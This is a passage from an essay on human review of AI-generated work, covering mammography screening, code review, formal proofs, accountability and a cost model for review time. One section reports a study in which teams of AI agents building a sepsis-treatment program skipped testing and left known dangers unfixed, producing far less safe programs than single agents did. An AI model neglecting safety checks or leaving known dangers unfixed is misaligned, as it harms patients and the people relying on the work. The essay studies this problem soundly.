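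The sorting may well be poor. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, suggests sorting changes by how much damage they could do, regardless of who wrote them. Changes to payments, access rules or database structure would go to an engineer who owns that area. This is sensible because some errors do more harm than others, although the model above treats them all as equally harmful.

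The best test of sorting by risk comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to one in which AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk examinations.

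Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the other group. False alarms led to callbacks for almost the same share of women, 1.5% and 1.4%. A higher detection rate does not necessarily benefit patients, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the AI method was not meaningfully worse.

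This is much stronger evidence than anything available for code review. But the marks on the images may have helped radiologists see cancers they would have missed, so the evidence doesn't show how much the sorting contributed. A radiologist also read every examination, whereas Meta's system lets changes it classifies as safe merge without human review. Mammograms are unusually easy to study because the cancers that screening misses tend to show up within a few years. By contrast, an insurer that sorts claims by risk may never learn which of its quick denials were wrong.

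### More work for the author

An author using an AI agent can spend minutes producing a change that takes a colleague an hour to understand. Several remedies shift part of that work back to the author.

Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to their team's process had helped most with review. The most popular answer, which 27% put in their top two, was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it. Almost as many, 26%, chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. Accepting only code changes that are ready, for example because they already pass the automated build, got 15%, and blocking code changes above a certain size got 11%. These figures reflect developers' opinions, and nobody measured whether fewer errors escaped review.

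Self-review probably reduces the load on reviewers because people fix mistakes that a reviewer would have had to find, and because the time it takes limits how much they can submit. A developer who can generate five changes a day will submit fewer if each one needs an hour's checking first. But people can easily claim to have checked their work when they haven't. One engineering manager told the researchers that he asks his staff to run the team's AI reviewer before they submit, and then runs the same questions himself to see whether they did.

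Smaller changes are easier to read, and 47% of the survey's respondents said that the changes they had recently encountered were too large at least half the time. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code. If an author splits one large change into five linked ones, the reviewer may have to work out how they fit together, and a fault caused by the interaction of two pieces may not be visible in either.

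Automated tests can reject submissions before a person reviews them. According to Chiang, large numbers of pull requests have not been a problem for curl, because no one looks at one until it has passed all 200 of the project's automated jobs. This takes little of the reviewers' time once the jobs exist, but someone has to write and maintain them. If an author's AI agent writes both the code and its tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

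STOC requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper as evidence that its authors understand their work. In it, an author, visible on screen, explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching all 1,665 videos at 25 minutes each would take almost 700 hours, so they will probably do more to deter authors who can't explain their papers than to inform reviewers. The organisers ask for substance over polish, but a nervous speaker with a good theorem could still be at a disadvantage.

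A proof that a computer can check saves the reviewer the most reading. The author writes a precise statement of what a program must do and a formal proof that the program does it, and a small checking program verifies every step. The reviewer has to read the statement and trust the checker but can skip the proof, even if it runs to 100,000 lines. This has worked well for compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. Yang and colleagues (2011) fed randomly generated programs to 11 C compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its main stages translate correctly. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no wrong translations in the part the proof covers.

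The weak point of a formal proof is the statement it proves. A proof that Grafana's query returned the right rows would not have covered the query's effect on a busy database unless somebody had included a limit on the load. AI can write much of a formal proof, but a person still has to decide whether the statement describes what people need. Much of the work that organisations give to AI also has no formal standard of correctness. For example, nobody can define "medically necessary" in a form that a proof checker could use.

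### AI reviewers

Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues mostly liked using AI for review, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up. Two likely reasons are that overloaded people turn to AI and that somebody has to check the AI's comments.

In the survey, 54% of respondents said these comments missed important issues at least half the time, 53% said they were too long or complicated that often, and 28% said they were hard or slow to verify that often.

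An AI reviewer can reduce or increase the number of errors that escape, depending on what the human reviewer does next. In the earlier example of 60 items with three errors, 1.35 errors escape without an AI reviewer. Suppose the AI catches half of the errors, but reading its comments takes two of the human reviewer's eight minutes per item. If the reviewer spends the other six minutes reading the work, about 0.82 errors escape, or 1.11 if the errors the AI misses are also twice as hard for a person to find. If the reviewer instead approves whatever the AI doesn't flag, all 1.5 of the missed errors escape, which is more than without the AI.

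In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports hearing from developers whose colleagues just approve a change if the AI has no real comments on it. This is hearsay, but 46% of Newman and colleagues' respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents had found ways to deal with most of the problems of AI review, but not with overreliance.

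In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. This arrangement is the one most likely to miss the errors the agents made when writing the code. The survey also found that 45% consider review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Both results are plausible, but they benefit the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells a separate reviewer. A survey without a sponsor in the business would be more convincing.

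In the same survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This catches the AI's false alarms but not the errors it missed, which can then reach customers. Organisations could count these errors by tracking the defects customers receive, but only 22% of respondents said theirs did, while 30% said theirs tracked how many tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for text) their AI tools used.

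### Slowing down on purpose

A process can also be slow by design. *Kill Chain* recounts Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of how the US-led coalition chose urgent targets from its air operations centre during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American and British officers led different shifts. The Americans pressed ahead, while the British stopped to reconsider risks and benefits before approving a strike, and several times kept the operation from moving too fast. Fyfe credited them with "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant civilian damage.

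The British officers went slower, but they also worked under stricter rules of engagement, which may have prevented the deaths by ruling out the riskiest strikes. A fast team could have refused those strikes too. The shifts may also have faced different targets. Baker's account doesn't give the number of strikes on each shift. If British officers approved 30, having no accidents would be consistent with a true accident rate of up to about 10%. The account also doesn't cover any harm from the caution, such as killings by targets who got away.

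A pause helps most if someone uses it to check the work. Another week on the target list would have changed nothing for the school in Minab if nobody had looked at a new image. Amazon's requirement for a second approval has the same weakness if the second person is too busy to read what they are approving.

Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions is different because the affected customer usually notices the mistake. A customer whose bookings vanish will complain within hours, and the company can then restore them without having reviewed anything. The hold also delays deletions without reducing how many go through. If 20 arrive each day and each waits two days, about 40 are pending at any time, but 20 still go through every day. A hold suits actions that people rarely need immediately and can't reverse afterwards. A two-day hold on every code change would leave developers building on work that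 might still disappear.

### Deciding in advance who is responsible

The LeadDev survey described a case in which one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. When asked who is accountable for how the change behaves, 48% of respondents named the person who requested it and 14% named the person who approved it. Teams that haven't settled this beforehand will have to argue about it during an outage, when everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

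Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* to test different ways of assigning responsibility. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers deliberately set goals that could not both be met, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach the 95% target. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

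A single agent usually leaned towards safety, but a team of nine copies of the same model, with one manager and eight coders, often did not. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix any dangers they found. Once the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, most of the gap disappeared.

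They then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close it, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked for some models but not all. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document that set out what safety required.

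The effect varied a lot between tasks. When the agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points less safe than the single agent. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, and a programme run by Anthropic supported the work. People may respond differently from language models to being named. Still, the result resembles psychologists' findings since the 1960s that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

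For human reviewers, the equivalent would be a named owner for each process, who can reduce the volume, add staff or switch the system off. The owner should be whoever sets the quota, and should have to sign it. Naming the reviewer as owner would only formalize the crumple zone, since reviewers rarely control their own workload.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop the work, and it has to be safe for them to use it. Transocean, which ran the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, gave every worker on board the right to halt an unsafe job. On the day of the 2010 blowout, which killed eleven people, the crew got worrying results from a pressure test but explained them away and carried on. A right to stop doesn't help people who don't recognise the danger, or who expect trouble for a false alarm. A reviewer with a quota of 240 items a day falls behind with every pause, so the quota would have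 to allow for stops. Managers could also check whether anyone ever uses the right, because a year without a stop means either that the system is working extremely well or that people are afraid to speak up.

An investigation after a failure should cover the decisions that led to the final approval as well as the approval itself. It should establish how many items the reviewer had that day, what the screen showed, who set the workload, and whether anyone had warned that it was too high. Much of this can't be reconstructed later unless the organisation was already recording it, and 24% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said theirs tracked nothing about code review. Aviation shows that people will volunteer information when it is safe to do so. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes with some protection from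 penalties, and it has received more than two million reports. The protection excludes crimes and deliberate violations, so under the same terms a reviewer who knowingly signed unread work wouldn't be protected.

### The harm that waiting does

Nearly all of these remedies cause delays, and delays can also kill people. Hanna and colleagues (2020) combined studies of seven kinds of cancer and found that a four-week delay in treatment was associated with a 6% to 13% higher risk of death. A security fix waiting for review leaves the software's users exposed. Soldiers make the same argument about targeting, where a slow decision can let an enemy attack first.

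The detection model gives a rough way to weigh the two harms. Let *p* be the chance that an item contains an error, H the harm that an escaped error does, and *c* the cost of each extra minute of review, including the harm to whoever is waiting. The expected cost of reading for *t* minutes is

pH × e^(−kt) + ct

This is lowest when

t = (1/k) × ln(pkH/c)

provided the result is above zero. With *p* at 5% and *k* at 0.1, an error that does as much harm as 1,000 minutes of review justifies about 16 minutes of reading. One that does ten times as much harm justifies 39 minutes. If an error does less harm than 200 minutes of review, the formula gives a negative time, and the item is better left unread. So a hospital could rightly refuse to spend half an hour checking each AI-written appointment reminder, and a military couldn't use the same reasoning to skip a check on a target.

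These quantities are hard to estimate, and people who want a faster process will tend to exaggerate *c*. Errors also cause delays. Naito recounts that in 2020 the World Health Organization paused part of a major trial of COVID-19 treatments because of a published paper whose data nobody could verify. More careful review of the paper might have prevented this delay.

Naito answers the objection by arguing that a right to submit something doesn't include a right to have it processed immediately, and that an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway, through queues and careless reading. That is fair for patents, since an applicant can keep the original filing date while the application waits. But waiting can harm a patient with a growing tumour, even if they keep their place in the queue. Hospitals therefore treat the most urgent cases first, and reviewers could also set priorities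 by considering the harm of waiting as well as the risk of error.

When there still isn't enough time to review everything, an organisation can choose what happens to unchecked items. Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without review, which cost it money but left no patient with the bill. A software team can leave unreviewed changes unmerged. A commander can hold off striking an unchecked target, though sparing a real military site may lead to deaths elsewhere. A mammogram has no safe default, because a missed cancer and a needless biopsy both do harm, so a screening service that is short of radiologists has to sort its patients well or find more people to read the scans.
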